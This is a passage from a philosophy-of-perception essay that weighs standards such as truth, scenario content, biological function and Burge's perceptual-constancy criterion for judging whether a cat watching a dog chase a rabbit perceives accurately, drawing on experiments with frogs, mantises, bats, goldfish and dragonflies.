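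The example doesn't show that the rest of the content works like a predicate in a sentence. Burge's later book, *Perception* (2022), suggests that it need not resemble words. It develops a formal semantics for perceptual states and explains how their structure is embedded in an iconic format, one that represents things the way a picture does. "That dog" may therefore fairly describe the content even if nothing in the cat's brain resembles a word.

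Peacocke's ways of filling the space around the perceiver make up what he calls scenario content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of it comes down to four steps:

1. Take an origin and a set of axes centred on the perceiver's body.
2. For every point that the perceiver can discriminate, specify whether a surface is there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation.
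3. Collect all the ways of filling the space that give those points those values. Call this set *S*.
4. The perception is correct if the actual way in which things fill the space, *a*, belongs to the set: *a* ∈ *S*.

A realistic painting of a lawn fits many possible lawns, which may differ in anything the painting doesn't show, such as what lies under the soil. A perceptual state likewise fits many possible arrangements of a scene, and the state of an animal with coarser vision would rule out fewer of them.

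Scenario content doesn't have the form of a sentence, but its correctness is still all-or-nothing, because *a* either belongs to *S* or doesn't. To say that the cat is only slightly wrong about the gap, we need a measure of how far *a* is from the nearest member of *S*. With a measure of closeness, both pictures and propositions can be accurate to a degree, so Crane's contrast between degrees and all-or-nothing verdicts is not the same as the contrast between pictures and propositions.

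Scenario content also leaves out much of what matters in a chase. Peacocke noticed that people can see the same figure as either a tilted square or an upright diamond, although the surfaces fill the space in the same way. To explain the difference, he added another layer, proto-propositional content, which consists of objects, properties and relations but not concepts. Someone who sees a diamond sees the figure as symmetrical about the lines that bisect its angles. The cat would need this layer too, because a description of coloured surfaces does not include the fact that one animal is fleeing another.

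Peacocke at first denied that a creature with no concepts could have scenario content, which would have excluded a cat that lacks them. He later changed his mind. The four steps don't require the perceiver to have a concept of hue or orientation, since we need those concepts only to describe the content.

### Truth-conditions without sentences

On two common theories of content, the cat's state can have a truth-condition even if the cat has nothing like a sentence in its head. The first theory treats the content of a state as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. The state is true if the actual world is in the set. The cat's set would contain every world in which a dog is two metres behind a rabbit that is fleeing from it, and the cat doesn't need a subject or predicate to have a state with that content. The second theory, scenario content, is similar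 but uses arrangements of the space around a body instead of whole worlds.

The other theory, derived from Bertrand Russell, treats content as an ordered list of objects and properties. For the chase, the list would be ⟨⟨dog, rabbit⟩, chasing⟩. Reversing the animals would give the content that the rabbit is chasing the dog. The parts of this content are the two animals and the relation themselves, not words or concepts for them. Many philosophers think such lists are too coarse for human beliefs, because someone may believe that Jocasta is beautiful without believing that Oedipus' mother is, although they are the same woman. This coarseness may be an advantage when we describe animals. Davidson doubted that anything could settle whether a dog barking up an oak takes it to be an oak or the oldest tree in sight. If the content contains the tree itself, we don't have to choose between those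 descriptions.

In a minimal sense, a truth-condition simply divides the ways the world might be into those that would make a state correct and those that would not. If the cat's state has an accuracy condition, it also has a truth-condition in this sense, which is whatever would make the state fully accurate. In a stronger sense, a state has a truth-condition only if it expresses a proposition that the cat could deny, combine with others or draw conclusions from. Evans's claim about perception requires only the minimal sense, and nothing in the cat's behaviour on the wall suggests that its state has a truth-condition in the stronger sense.

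In 1998, Hutto argued that even simple states have conditions for being correct, but that calling these truth-conditions is a mistake. He defends a modest form of biosemantics, in which the standard for a state is what natural selection preserved it for doing. Ruth Millikan's example is the honeybee's dance. Such dances spread because they sent other bees to nectar, and a dance is correct if it maps the nectar's location. Hutto accepts most of Millikan's theory but rejects her view, shared by David Papineau and Colin McGinn, that such states are true or false.

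Hutto's argument depends on how we find out which proposition someone believes. In his example, Farah believes her homework is due on 21 March. She agrees that it is due tomorrow but denies that it is due on the first day of spring, because she doesn't know these are the same day. Her answers show how she thinks of the date. A bee can't accept or reject descriptions of nectar, so we have no grounds for assigning it one proposition rather than another. If there is no proposition, he asks, "What is true?" But he keeps the idea of correctness, because he thinks a state with no correctness conditions would have no content.

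The argument shows that bees lack the finely distinguished propositions that Farah believes. It leaves open that the content of their perception is a set of possible worlds or a list of objects and properties, since these can match the world or fail to match it without anyone choosing between descriptions. Hutto's remaining disagreement with Millikan is mostly about which content to assign. He prefers contents about what things offer the creature, such as something to eat, and warns that even "eatable" is our concept, not the animal's. For the cat, the content might be closer to "keep away from that" than to "that is a dog".

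### Usefulness for action

Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, thinks perception may not describe the world at all. On her account, a perceptual state stands for something the animal could do to meet one of its needs. It is more like an instruction than a report, and we should assess it for appropriateness. It is appropriate if and only if carrying it out in the situation would satisfy the need the action serves, whether or not the animal does so. For example, if a cat's perceptual state is an instruction to stay on a wall, it is appropriate if staying there would keep the cat safe.

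Springle draws on several kinds of research. Engineers have built vision systems that steer a surveillance camera to follow a person without identifying what the camera is following. Kathleen Akins argued that the human temperature sense, unlike a thermometer, mainly registers how heat and cold affect the body. Karen Neander reviewed research on the brains of frogs and toads and found that the scientists judge whether the animals' responses are appropriate but say little about errors in what the animals' states represent.

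Burge has a strong argument for keeping usefulness separate from accuracy. A cat that always sees dogs as nearer than they are may live longer because of the error, and very accurate vision might be a disadvantage to an animal that has to react fast. Springle agrees that usefulness and accuracy can differ, but uses the point against Burge. She asks why we should think perception has the function of being accurate if natural selection favors only useful perception. Burge's answer relies on evidence of perceptual constancy, and Springle disputes his reading of that evidence too.

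Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, argues for accuracy from failed actions. Animals and people often fail to do what they set out to do, and we must often explain the failure by an inaccurate perception that guided them. Suppose the cat pounces on the rabbit and lands short. On Springle's account, the instruction to pounce was inappropriate because carrying it out would not have got the cat its meal. That is true, but it comes close to repeating that the pounce failed. If the cat's state represented the rabbit as nearer than it was, that explains why the cat landed short and not, say, to the left. Hill adds that information alone can't provide this explanation, because in his view the information in a state may be irrelevant or too sparse for the task but isn't mistaken.

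Appropriateness is also a poor measure of what a spectator sees. The cat on the wall has little to do except stay there, which would also be appropriate in many scenes without a chase. Springle could say that the cat's state includes several possible actions, such as waiting for the dog to leave and then going after the rabbit. But two states that lead to the same actions would still be equally appropriate, even if they seem to present very different scenes.

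In *Perceptual Precision*, Prettyman proposes another standard, based on how finely perception distinguishes the properties that matter most for action. A cat that judges every distance to be 20 per cent shorter than it is could still perceive well by this standard if it can tell very similar distances apart. This is a sensible way to compare the eyesight of two animals, but we can't use it to judge whether the cat is right that the dog is two metres behind the rabbit.

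### The view that seeing is never right or wrong

Travis (2004), in *The Silence of the Senses*, denies that perceptual experience is in itself veridical or delusive. He thinks it can mislead us without representing anything. In Siegel's account of his argument, a lemon, a lemon-shaped soap and a small football disguised as a lemon can all look alike. Their shared look doesn't settle whether a thing would have to be a lemon or a soap to be the way it looks, so Travis concludes that looks can't determine what an experience represents. Similarly, a dog, a fox in poor light and a well-made mechanical dog might look the same to the cat.

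Siegel thinks the most sensible reply is that the thing must have the properties that make up the look, such as being yellowish, rough and lemon-shaped. Soap with these properties is the way it looks, and anyone who takes it for a lemon makes a separate mistake. If this is right, the cat's state probably presents a four-legged thing of a certain size moving in a certain way, and we would need more evidence to add that it presents a dog.

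Travis's argument may not apply to the cat. Wilson (2018), in *Are the Senses Silent?*, sets out the conditions for the kind of representation Travis argues against. Among other things, the experience must have a face value that the perceiver can accept or decline, and the perceiver must be able to recognise what it represents. A cat that can't reflect on its experience would probably meet neither condition. But Wilson also says that Travis allows for representation, and even misrepresentation, in parts of the brain. Travis could therefore accept that a state in the cat's visual system misrepresents where the dog is, but would deny that the cat's conscious seeing is mistaken.

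McDowell also distinguishes states of a sensory system from perceptions that belong to the whole animal. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, report two of Burge's replies. The first is that psychologists say they are explaining the animal's perception. The second is that they test their theories of human vision against what people say they see. Burge can use only the first reply for cats, since they can't report what they see. Someone judging a cat's perception would have to look at whether the state guides what the whole cat does, rather than at reports.

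Relational theorists, who treat seeing as a relation to the thing seen, reach a conclusion like Travis's for a different reason. Locatelli and Wilson count Michael Martin's naïve realism, John Campbell's relational view and Bill Brewer's object view as relational theories. In a hallucination, the perceiver has nothing to be related to. Ganson and colleagues explain that relational theorists must therefore accept disjunctivism, the view that ordinary perception and hallucination share no kind of perceptual state that is accurate in one case and inaccurate in the other. If the cat seems to see a chase on an empty lawn, they will say that it isn't seeing a chase, rather than that it is seeing one inaccurately.

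That is a reasonable description of the empty lawn, but it helps less when the cat sees both animals and misjudges the gap between them. Siegel argues that standard relational views don't have to reject accuracy. Even if seeing is basically a relation to the dog, the cat still sees the dog as having properties, such as being in a certain place, and the dog either has them or lacks them. A relational theorist could avoid this conclusion by leaving properties out of the account of how things look, but Siegel finds that implausible.

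Hutto's earlier view gave up truth but kept correctness. In a 2012 book that Springle discusses, he and Erik Myin go further and argue that basic perceivers are "aspectual respondents" and not "attributive claimants". On this view, the cat would respond to aspects of the dog, such as its speed, without attributing anything to it, so the cat would have nothing to be wrong about. Hutto and Myin also argue, against Burge, that the sciences of perception would apparently not collapse if this were so. Many studies of frogs may not need attribution, but explaining the short pounce seems to require it.

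### Five cases

The cat's state presents a rabbit fleeing from a dog two metres behind it. The table shows what each standard implies when the actual scene differs from this in some way. Where an animal is missing from the scene, we assume that nothing on the lawn caused the cat's visual system to present it. For biological function, we assume that natural selection preserved states of this kind because they kept cats away from dangerous animals. For appropriateness, we assume that the instruction is to stay on the wall.

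| Standard | The dog is a fox | The rabbit is running for its burrow and has not noticed the dog | The gap is 2.5 metres | Only the rabbit is there | Nothing is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | False | False | False | False | False |
| "That F" | Picks out both animals, wrong about the kind of one | Picks out both, wrong about the fleeing | Picks out both, slightly wrong about the gap | Picks out only the rabbit | Picks out neither |
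| Scenario content | Correct if the visible surfaces match | Correct | Incorrect, by a little | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Biological function | Correct if foxes are among the dangers | Correct | Correct if the difference never mattered for safety | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Appropriateness | Appropriate | Appropriate | Appropriate | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| No standard for seeing | Sees a fox and a rabbit | Sees both animals | Sees both animals | Sees the rabbit | Sees neither |

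Neither truth nor appropriateness distinguishes between the five cases, though this partly depends on what we assume about the state. If "two metres" means "roughly two metres", the state is true when the gap is two and a half. If the content is about a particular dog, it may be neither true nor false when no dog is there. If the state instructs a hungry cat to wait until the dog has gone, it is inappropriate when the rabbit is alone, because the cat could miss a meal by waiting. But the instruction to stay on the wall is appropriate even when the lawn is empty, so we can learn little about what the cat sees by judging appropriateness.

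The burrow case is the most important one for deciding whether the cat sees a chase. The cat's perceptual state presents both animals' positions and movements correctly, and its only error is presenting the rabbit as fleeing. Scenario content without Peacocke's extra layer misses this error, as does a standard based on keeping the cat safe. Judging the state by truth does catch the error, but doesn't distinguish it from seeing a chase on an empty lawn. Content of the form "that F" identifies both animals and places the error in the relation between them.

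Accuracy in Burge's form, together with a scale for errors in quantities such as distance, is therefore the best standard for the cat. With it, we can say which animal the cat is wrong about, in what respect and, for distances, by how much. We can still call the cat's perceptual state true, in the minimal sense, when it is accurate in every respect. Usefulness is better as evidence than as the standard, because a pattern of successful and failed actions can help to show what the state presents.

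This standard makes finer distinctions, but that doesn't prove that the cat's state has a content for it to apply to. If we can explain everything the cat does without supposing that its state attributes anything to the dog or the rabbit, then Springle, or Hutto and Myin, may be right about cats. The experiment with moving triangles doesn't settle this. Its unrelated pair was close to the burrow case, but the cats may have told it from a real chase by the pattern of movement alone, without attributing fleeing to either triangle.

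## Testing whether the state is about things or only about stimulation

The cat sees the chase only through the light that reaches its two retinas. A state that only tracked this light could be reliable, and even useful, without being right or wrong about a rabbit. Burge thinks vision science gives us a way to distinguish such a state from one about the rabbit itself.

### One image and many possible rabbits

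A rabbit 0.2 metres long, seen side-on from 5 metres away, takes up an angle of about 2.3 degrees at the cat's eye. A simple formula connects the three quantities:

size = 2 × distance × tan(visual angle / 2)

A rabbit half as long at half the distance would take up the same viewing angle, and so would a 0.4-metre hare at 10 metres. *Size and shape constancy in consumer virtual reality* points out that infinitely many combinations of size and distance produce the same angle. Burge calls this ambiguity the underdetermination problem. He treats it as mathematical and thinks it remains even when we include the visual system's other signals, such as those about eye position.

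Visual systems usually get the cause of an ambiguous image right because the world is fairly regular. When the outline of a table changes smoothly, the cause is almost always a rigid table seen from new angles rather than a table changing shape. Burge's "formation principles" are the laws by which a visual system responds to an ambiguous image as if its usual cause were present. The cat doesn't have to know or apply these laws. When the cause is unusual, the same laws produce an illusion.

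Suppose that on a hazy morning the cat's visual system uses a distance of 10 metres when the rabbit is only 5 metres away. The formula then gives a length of 0.4 metres, twice the true figure. The retina has registered the angle correctly, and the 0.4-metre length is not a property of the light. A 0.4-metre hare 10 metres away would have produced the same angle, and the estimate would have been right, so its accuracy depends on what is on the lawn. Doubling the distance estimate also doubles the size estimate, so virtual reality researchers can work back from the size a person perceives to the distance that the person's visual system must have used.

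The arithmetic doesn't prove that the cat's state is about size. A sceptic can say that some quantity in the cat's brain has doubled and that we have chosen to read it in metres. To answer this, we need evidence that the state follows the rabbit's size even when the image changes.

### Burge's criterion

For Burge, a perceptual constancy is a capacity to represent something as the same, not just to respond to it in the same way. If a cat has size constancy, it sees a rabbit as the same size while the rabbit runs away and its image on the cat's retina shrinks. Burge proposes that a sensory system is perceptual, and so produces states that can be accurate or inaccurate, if and only if it has such constancies.

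In *Origins of Perception*, which Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese, Burge calls the "if" half of this claim trivial, since he already counts perceptual constancies as capacities to represent. He treats the "only if" half as mainly an empirical conjecture. He thinks that if a sense has no constancies, scientists can explain what it does without mentioning accuracy.

This makes the criterion harder to apply than it looks. We can observe that an animal's response stays the same when the light changes, but not whether this constancy is perceptual, and Burge declines to define perceptual constancy in other terms. He does say that one sign of it is processing specific to one property. Size constancy has to compensate for changes in distance, and colour constancy for changes in illumination. A sense that merely filters out noise or averages many signals tends to do so in the same way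 whatever the property.

Bacteria and moths find their way towards or away from light by responding only to stimulation. Such an organism compares how strongly different parts of its body are stimulated, turns towards the stronger side and repeats the process. The strength of the stimulation and its place on the body are enough to explain the organism's path. Ganson and colleagues describe how the bacterium *E. coli* finds a suitable temperature. Heat changes the shape of receptors in its membrane, which starts a chain of chemical reactions that affects how its flagella rotate. As a result, it changes direction more often where it is too warm or too cold. If it swims somewhere harmful, we don't have to suppose that it was mistaken about a heat source.

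Burge thinks a process can be complex and still only register stimulation. Some ants wander away from the nest by a winding route and return in an almost straight line. In one kind of mechanism, the ant's nervous system adds up the energy spent on steps and the stress on its joints during turns, and the total correlates with the distance and direction of home. Burge denies that such a system represents space unless perception supplies some of its input, because no stage of the processing separates the stimulation from the ground the ant is crossing. This is hard to accept. If someone picks up a returning ant and puts it down a few metres away, it will walk to a spot about that far from the nest. It is natural to say that the ant is wrong about where the nest is, but Burge would say only that a useful correlation has broken down.

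Even vision begins with states that only register stimulation. Burge explains in *Reply to Block* (2014) that these states correlate with features of the surroundings, and have the function of doing so, but do not have accuracy conditions. He therefore applies the test to particular capacities rather than whole senses. The taste of salt seems to involve no constancy, but locating a taste on the tongue does, because it draws on a sense of the body's layout. Burge also doubts that smell is perceptual. According to Coliva's *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity* (2012), he thinks the mixtures of chemicals reaching the nose are too shapeless to give smell a stable object.

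### Frogs, mantises, bats and fish

Research on frogs illustrates the test. Adams and Maher quote Peter Schulte's summary of it in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*. Around 1960, scientists found cells in the frog's retina that respond strongly to small, dark, moving spots. They called these cells "bug detectors" and thought they were almost entirely responsible for the frog's attempts to feed. If so, the frog would be responding to the size of the image. David Ingle and others later varied the size and distance of objects. Frogs usually ignored a small image cast by a large, distant object, but responded to a large image cast by a small object very close by. Their behaviour fitted the size of the object rather than the size of the image.

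Praying mantises failed a similar test. *Small or far away?* describes an experiment in which mantises wore coloured filters over their eyes and watched simulated prey on a screen. Each eye received a slightly different image, so the researchers could change the prey's apparent distance without moving the screen. They separately varied the visual angle the prey took up. If mantises preferred to strike at prey of a particular physical size, their preferred angle should have shrunk as the simulated distance grew. The table gives the angles that drew the most strikes, and its last two columns apply the size formula to them.

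| Simulated distance | Angle that drew the most strikes | Prey size this implies | Angle that would keep the prey at 0.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 11.25° | 0.5 cm | 11.25° |
| 3.75 cm | 25.31° | 1.7 cm | 7.5° |
| 5.63 cm | 25.31° | 2.5 cm | 5.0° |

The preferred angle more than doubled when it should have halved. The mantises did respond to simulated distance, and struck most often when it was 2.5 centimetres. These strikes look like the result of an illusion, since there was no prey at that distance. But the researchers simulated the distance by shifting one eye's image relative to the other's, and a mantis could respond to that shift without representing distance. To rule this out, we would need to know whether mantises respond the same way when a different cue indicates the same distance.

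An animal may also register both angle and distance without combining them. Heinrich and Wiegrebe (2013), in *Size Constancy in Bat Biosonar?*, tested this with echoes from virtual objects. A bat's counterpart of visual angle is the range of angles from which an object reflects sound. The bats first learned to distinguish two objects that differed only in this range. The researchers then mixed in objects at other distances to see whether the bats would sort them by their actual width. The bats could distinguish both the angles and the distances well but did not use them to work out width.

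According to *The visual challenges of short-range navigation in teleost fish*, goldfish and archerfish can learn an object's absolute size and pick it out when its apparent size changes with distance. The evidence on shape is mixed. *Visual Perception of Photographs of Rotated 3D Objects in Goldfish (Carassius auratus)* describes early experiments in which goldfish recognised rectangles turned by up to 30 degrees, but not by 40 to 45 degrees. N. S. Sutherland and Bowman found that goldfish failed to recognise a plain square or diamond turned by 45 degrees, but succeeded if the shape had a knob on top. The fish could have relied on the knob, which is a simpler cue than the overall shape, so their success is weak evidence of shape constancy. Their failure with the plain shapes is not strong evidence against it either, because a square turned by 45 degrees is a diamond, and the fish had learned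 to tell squares from diamonds.

Researchers have reported size constancy in cats, monkeys, rats, dogs, ducks and pigeons, according to *Developmental Trajectories of Size Constancy as Implicitly Examined by Simple Reaction Times*. The paper notes that studies of this type rely on head turns, reaching movements or looking time, since the subjects can't report what they see. So there is some reason to think that the cat on the wall has a state about the rabbit's size.

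### When something in the stimulation stays the same

Goldfish and guppies can also identify a colour they have learned when the lighting changes. In a strict version of the test, published in 1985, Ingle trained goldfish to swim to one patch in a display of many colours. He then changed the lighting so that a different patch reflected the mixture of light that had come from the trained one. The fish still went to the trained patch, so they weren't simply looking for a particular mixture of light.

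They might have been using a ratio, though. Suppose that one patch reflects 60 per cent of red light and its neighbour reflects 30 per cent. If the red light doubles, the amount coming from each patch doubles, but the first amount is still twice the second. David Foster and Sérgio Nascimento showed in 1994 that ratios between the responses of the eye's colour receptors could, in principle, explain constancy in the colour relations between surfaces. An animal that relied on such ratios would be responding to something in the stimulation that hadn't changed, so we could explain its constancy by stimulation alone, which Burge says we can't do for perception. This objection is strongest against his simplest examples. He counts the colour constancy of bumblebees as perception, although some of it seems to occur in the retina, with almost no processing.

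Ratios probably can't explain everything, because they show only how light one surface is compared with another, while people see particular shades. Ganson and colleagues discuss Alan Gilchrist's theory that the human visual system treats the brightest surface in view as white and sets the other shades by comparison. This rule adds something that the ratios don't contain, and it produces illusions when the brightest surface is really grey. Such errors in an animal would be better evidence than a long run of correct choices, because they would show that its visual system goes beyond the ratios.

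### Shivering and the ability to correct an error

Adams and Maher accept that constancies are impressive but deny that they are enough for representation. They compare constancies with shivering. A mammal shivers when its core temperature falls, and the shivering has the function of indicating that fall. The response can misfire, because a mammal may also shiver when its core temperature hasn't fallen. Burge would class shivering as a mere sensory response. Adams and Maher ask why a response to something far away should have accuracy conditions when a response to something nearby has none.

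In their reconstruction, Burge answers that a constancy mechanism distinguishes the distant object from its effects on the perceiver, and that this amounts to distinguishing reality from appearance. They object that an image on the retina is a physical pattern, as real as the object, rather than an appearance, so a mechanism that separates the two only separates one real thing from another. They also don't think it matters that the image varies while the object stays the same. A sphere casts much the same shape of image from every side, so if such variation were necessary for perception, we would have to conclude that we perceive cubes but not spheres, which would be odd.

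They are right about appearance and reality, but Burge's argument doesn't need that step. The test is whether we need to mention accuracy to explain what the animal does, not whether the thing perceived is outside the body, since on his view an animal can also perceive its own body. If a mammal shivers when it isn't cold, it may be enough to say that the response misfired. To explain a cat's misjudged pounce, we also seem to need the distance to the rabbit that the cat's state represented. But the contrast is less sharp than Burge needs, because shivering also varies in strength, and someone might explain its strength in a similar way.

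Adams and Maher's other objection, which draws on the philosopher John Haugeland, is that a system has its own standard of accuracy only if it can change its behaviour in response to its errors. It doesn't have to notice or correct every error. A person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can act on the thought, but a window that should be shut can't do anything about being open, so the standard comes from outside it. A constancy mechanism that makes distant things look too small will go on doing so, and therefore doesn't meet the requirement.

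This is a weaker demand than Davidson's, since the animal doesn't need the concept of error. It also counts against a mechanism on its own more than against a cat, which can move its head, come closer and adjust its leap. Adams and Maher allow that constancy mechanisms may produce genuine representations as parts of larger systems, and they suggest that vervet monkeys might qualify if adults really correct their young. But it is doubtful that a state has to be correctable to be wrong. A straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Her visual state is wrong, and correcting her belief or her reach doesn't change how the stick looks.

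### Separating constancy from underdetermination

Ganson and colleagues argue that Burge has joined together things that can occur separately. When people look at something nearby, their eyes turn inwards. If the object is straight ahead, its distance is:

distance = (gap between the eyes / 2) / tan(angle between the lines of sight / 2)

For eyes 6 centimetres apart, the angle between their lines of sight is about 6.9 degrees when they look at something half a metre away and only 0.6 degrees at 6 metres, roughly where this cue stops being useful. A visual system that receives signals about the position of the eyes can get the distance from geometry, without assumptions about what the world is usually like. Yet Burge treats seeing distance in this way as a standard example of perception.

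Burge replies that the geometry can't guarantee that there is an object where the lines of sight meet. That is true, but the distance to that point is no less certain. Prisms would give him a better reply. A pair of prisms can bend the light so that the eyes have to turn further inwards to look at the same object. The position of the eyes then no longer determines the object's distance, so this cue is ambiguous too. But almost any sense can be stimulated by an abnormal cause. Something unusual could stimulate the heat receptors of *E. coli*, and if that is enough for underdetermination, then underdetermination doesn't distinguish vision from the senses of a bacterium.

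Burge also says that seeing distance involves a constancy, because a red circle and a blue square can look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists don't recognise this as a constancy. They add that under such a loose definition, taste would have constancies too, because a drinker can still detect juniper in slightly diluted gin.

Fruit flies raise the opposite difficulty. A fly turns to follow movement in the scene around it, but its own turning makes the scene sweep across its eyes the other way. If it also responded to that sweep, it would turn back and be stuck. It can avoid this by using the signals it sends to its own muscles, so that it responds only to real movement in the scene. This seems to be a constancy, but the fly has all the information it needs, and its visual system doesn't have to favour one possible cause over another. Burge would apparently have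 to say that it isn't a genuine constancy, which Ganson and colleagues consider ad hoc.

I think these cases show that constancies don't mark a sharp natural boundary around perception, but they do less to weaken constancy as evidence that a state is about things. In the rabbit's case, the image is compatible with many sizes, and a stable response to the rabbit's size would be hard to explain without mentioning size.

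Ganson and colleagues have one more objection, borrowed from the philosopher Fred Dretske, which applies even then. A rat that has found food near white walls will seek them out, but it will stop if the food stops appearing there. What white indicates to the rat therefore helps to explain its behaviour. *E. coli* would keep responding the same way whatever its states came to indicate. Instinctive behaviour that depends on a constancy can be just as fixed, and they argue that the meaning of the state then does not explain the behaviour. They may well be right about why a frog snaps at small moving things at all. The argument is less convincing about why a particular snap misses, since an error about distance could explain the miss even if the frog never learns from it.

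### Constancy that is only partial

Constancies are rarely perfect. Suppose the rabbit runs from 5 metres to 10 metres away. With full constancy, the cat's state would still present it as 0.2 metres long. If the state followed the image alone, the presented length would halve to 0.1 metres. If the presented length is 0.17 metres, constancy is 70 per cent complete: (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.7.

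Springle argues against Burge using research on such shortfalls, which psychologists call underconstancy. When experimenters ask people how large something looks, the answers tend to fall short of its real size, but when they ask how large it really is, people often give the right size or overestimate it. In 1902, Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange black cords on a white table so that the cords looked parallel, and people set them further apart at the far end. Walter Blumenfeld found a larger effect in 1913 with small lights in a dark alley. Gary Hatfield concludes that all of visual space contracts with distance, and Mark Wagner reached a similar view from his measurements. Hatfield adds that if people saw with full constancy, a long hallway wouldn't seem to narrow.

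Adams and Maher also use underconstancy to argue that a constancy mechanism doesn't always follow the same property of an object. But a state that is 70 per cent constant doesn't simply follow the image either. If it presents a 0.2-metre rabbit as 0.17 metres long, it is inaccurate by 15 per cent, and the standard of accuracy allows for degrees of error.

Some apparent underconstancy may not be an error. The far end of a hallway takes up a smaller angle than the near end, and *Minimal theory of 3D vision* argues that if we think of visual size as an angle, there is nothing to correct. The oval look of a tilted plate may be similar. Burge and Burge (2022) observe that this "perspectival shape" depends on the plate's real shape and its orientation to the viewer, so it isn't merely a fact about the retina. Hillebrand's cords are harder to explain this way, because people had to make them diverge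 before they looked parallel. If Hatfield is right, recovering physical sizes isn't the visual system's function, and we may have to describe the content of its states in terms of a contracted space. In that case, the figure of 0.17 metres might not be an error. So underconstancy doesn't show that a state concerns only the light, but it leaves open exactly what the state presents.

How experimenters present their stimuli also matters. *Does Vergence Affect Perceived Size?* reports that people's size constancy in pictures is only 10 to 45 per cent of what it is in the real world. An animal that fails a size constancy test with images on a screen might pass it with solid objects in a garden.

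### Senses that register the perceiver's own body

If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Akins calls most senses "narcissistic" because she thinks that, like the temperature sense, they register effects on the body. They may exaggerate a change that matters to the animal. In Springle's account, Akins distinguishes gathering the information an animal needs to act from representing objects as existing in the world. An animal might do the first very well without the second.

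Burge takes this seriously, and cites Akins's work as one of the main reasons he wrote his book. He can accept her account of temperature and still hold that vision is different. The same water produces different states in the two hands, but in size constancy different images produce the same state, and those images share the size of the object. If vision registered only the effect of light on the eye, we would expect different images to produce different states.

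A state can be about both an object and the perceiver. Perhaps the frog's state presents a fly as small enough to swallow, rather than as a certain number of millimetres long. Being small enough to swallow is still a relation between the frog and the fly, and the state would be wrong if the object were too big. Akins's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that animals perceive sizes as a ruler measures them, but it doesn't show that they perceive only what happens to their own bodies.

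### Judging a pass or a failure

An animal passes the test if its behaviour follows a property of an object when the image and other simple cues would lead it to do something else. The frogs come close to passing for size. A pass is good evidence, though not proof, that the animal has a state about that property, and the evidence is stronger if the animal also makes the errors we would expect from a wrong estimate. If the cat passes for size and its state presents the rabbit as 0.4 metres long, we can reasonably conclude that the cat is wrong about the rabbit.

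An animal that fails the test for one property may still pass it for another. The mantises showed no sign of representing the size of their prey, so we have no grounds for calling them wrong about it, but they may still represent its distance. If an animal failed every test we could devise, and we could explain all its behaviour by stimulation, as we can with *E. coli*, we would have no reason to describe its senses as accurate or inaccurate.

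However, most of these tests involve only one object at a time. A cat could correctly see the size and distance of both the dog and the rabbit without having any state that presents one as running away from the other.

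## Testing whether the two animals are picked out and one is seen as fleeing the other

For the cat to see a chase, its visual system has to pick out the dog and the rabbit as separate individuals, and some state has to present one as fleeing the other. The cat might instead follow both animals without relating them, or register that a chase is going on without keeping track of which animal is chasing the other.

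### Keeping hold of two objects

To register that the dog is gaining on the rabbit, the cat's visual system has to compare the same two things from one moment to the next. A description like "the brown thing on the left" would soon fail to pick out the same animal, since both may be brown and they keep changing sides. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that human vision solves this problem with a small number of visual indexes. Each index stays on an object as it moves, like a finger resting on it, without describing the object.

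Pylyshyn and Ron Storm tested the idea in 1988 with a task called multiple-object tracking. People saw a set of identical crosses, and up to five of them flashed to mark them as targets. All the crosses then moved unpredictably for several seconds. When something on the screen flashed again, people had to decide whether it was one of the targets. They could not tell the targets by appearance, yet with five targets they were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Psychologists often put the limit at about four objects, but the limit depends on how fast the objects move. George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri found in 2007 that people can follow as many as eight objects if they move slowly, and only one if they move fast enough.

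A chase involves only two animals. In 2007 Jude Mitchell, Kristy Sundberg and John Reynolds reported that macaques had learned to follow one or two targets among four identical moving patches, so following two targets at once doesn't require language. Cats may find this harder. Abdai and colleagues mention a suggestion by Claude Dumas and Dominique Dorais Pagé that a second target can distract a cat, because cats pursue one prey at a time.

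An index attributes nothing to its object, so it supplies the "that" in "that F" without the F. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed a fuller record, the object file, which keeps the features of one object together as the object moves or changes. In one of their experiments, published in 1992, letters appeared briefly inside separate frames and vanished. The empty frames then moved, and a letter appeared in one of them. People named this letter faster if it had appeared in the same frame before than if it had appeared in another one. The frame was in a new position by then, so the visual system had apparently stored the letter with the object rather than with a place on the screen.

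Features can also be assigned to the wrong object. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt (1982) briefly showed people a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end. People had to report the digits first and then any letters they had seen. They often gave a letter the colour of one of its neighbours, and did this more often than they reported a colour that was not in the display. Psychologists call such mistakes binding errors. Since people reported the letters last, some of the mistakes may have arisen in memory. Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman (1995) described a man with damage to both parietal lobes who combined the colours and shapes of letters wrongly even when he could look at them for ten seconds. His mistakes are less likely to have arisen in memory.

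A binding error assigns one object's feature to another, as when a cat sees the rabbit as moving at the dog's speed. The cat can make this error only if its visual system assigns speeds to particular animals. If the system registered only "brown, grey, fast, slow", and all four were present on the lawn, the list would be correct whichever animal was fast. Evidence that cats make binding errors would therefore be good evidence that their perceptual states have the form "that F".

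Telling two things apart does not require picking out both of them. Schellenberg points out that seeing something red and seeing something blue may both involve discriminating red from blue, but only the first involves singling out an instance of red. A cat's visual system could likewise register the boundary between the dog and the grass without anything in the cat representing the dog.

### A dragonfly neuron that follows one target

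Selective attention to an object doesn't seem to require self-consciousness, and some of the clearest evidence comes from dragonflies. They hunt small insects that often fly in swarms, so they have to settle on one. Wiederman and O'Carroll (2013), in *Selective attention in an insect visual neuron*, recorded from a dragonfly neuron that responds to small moving targets. When one target crossed the part of the visual field that the neuron covers, the strength and timing of the response depended on the target's path. When two targets crossed it together, the response matched what one of them would have produced alone, rather than an average or sum of the two. The response did not always match the target that produced the stronger response by itself.

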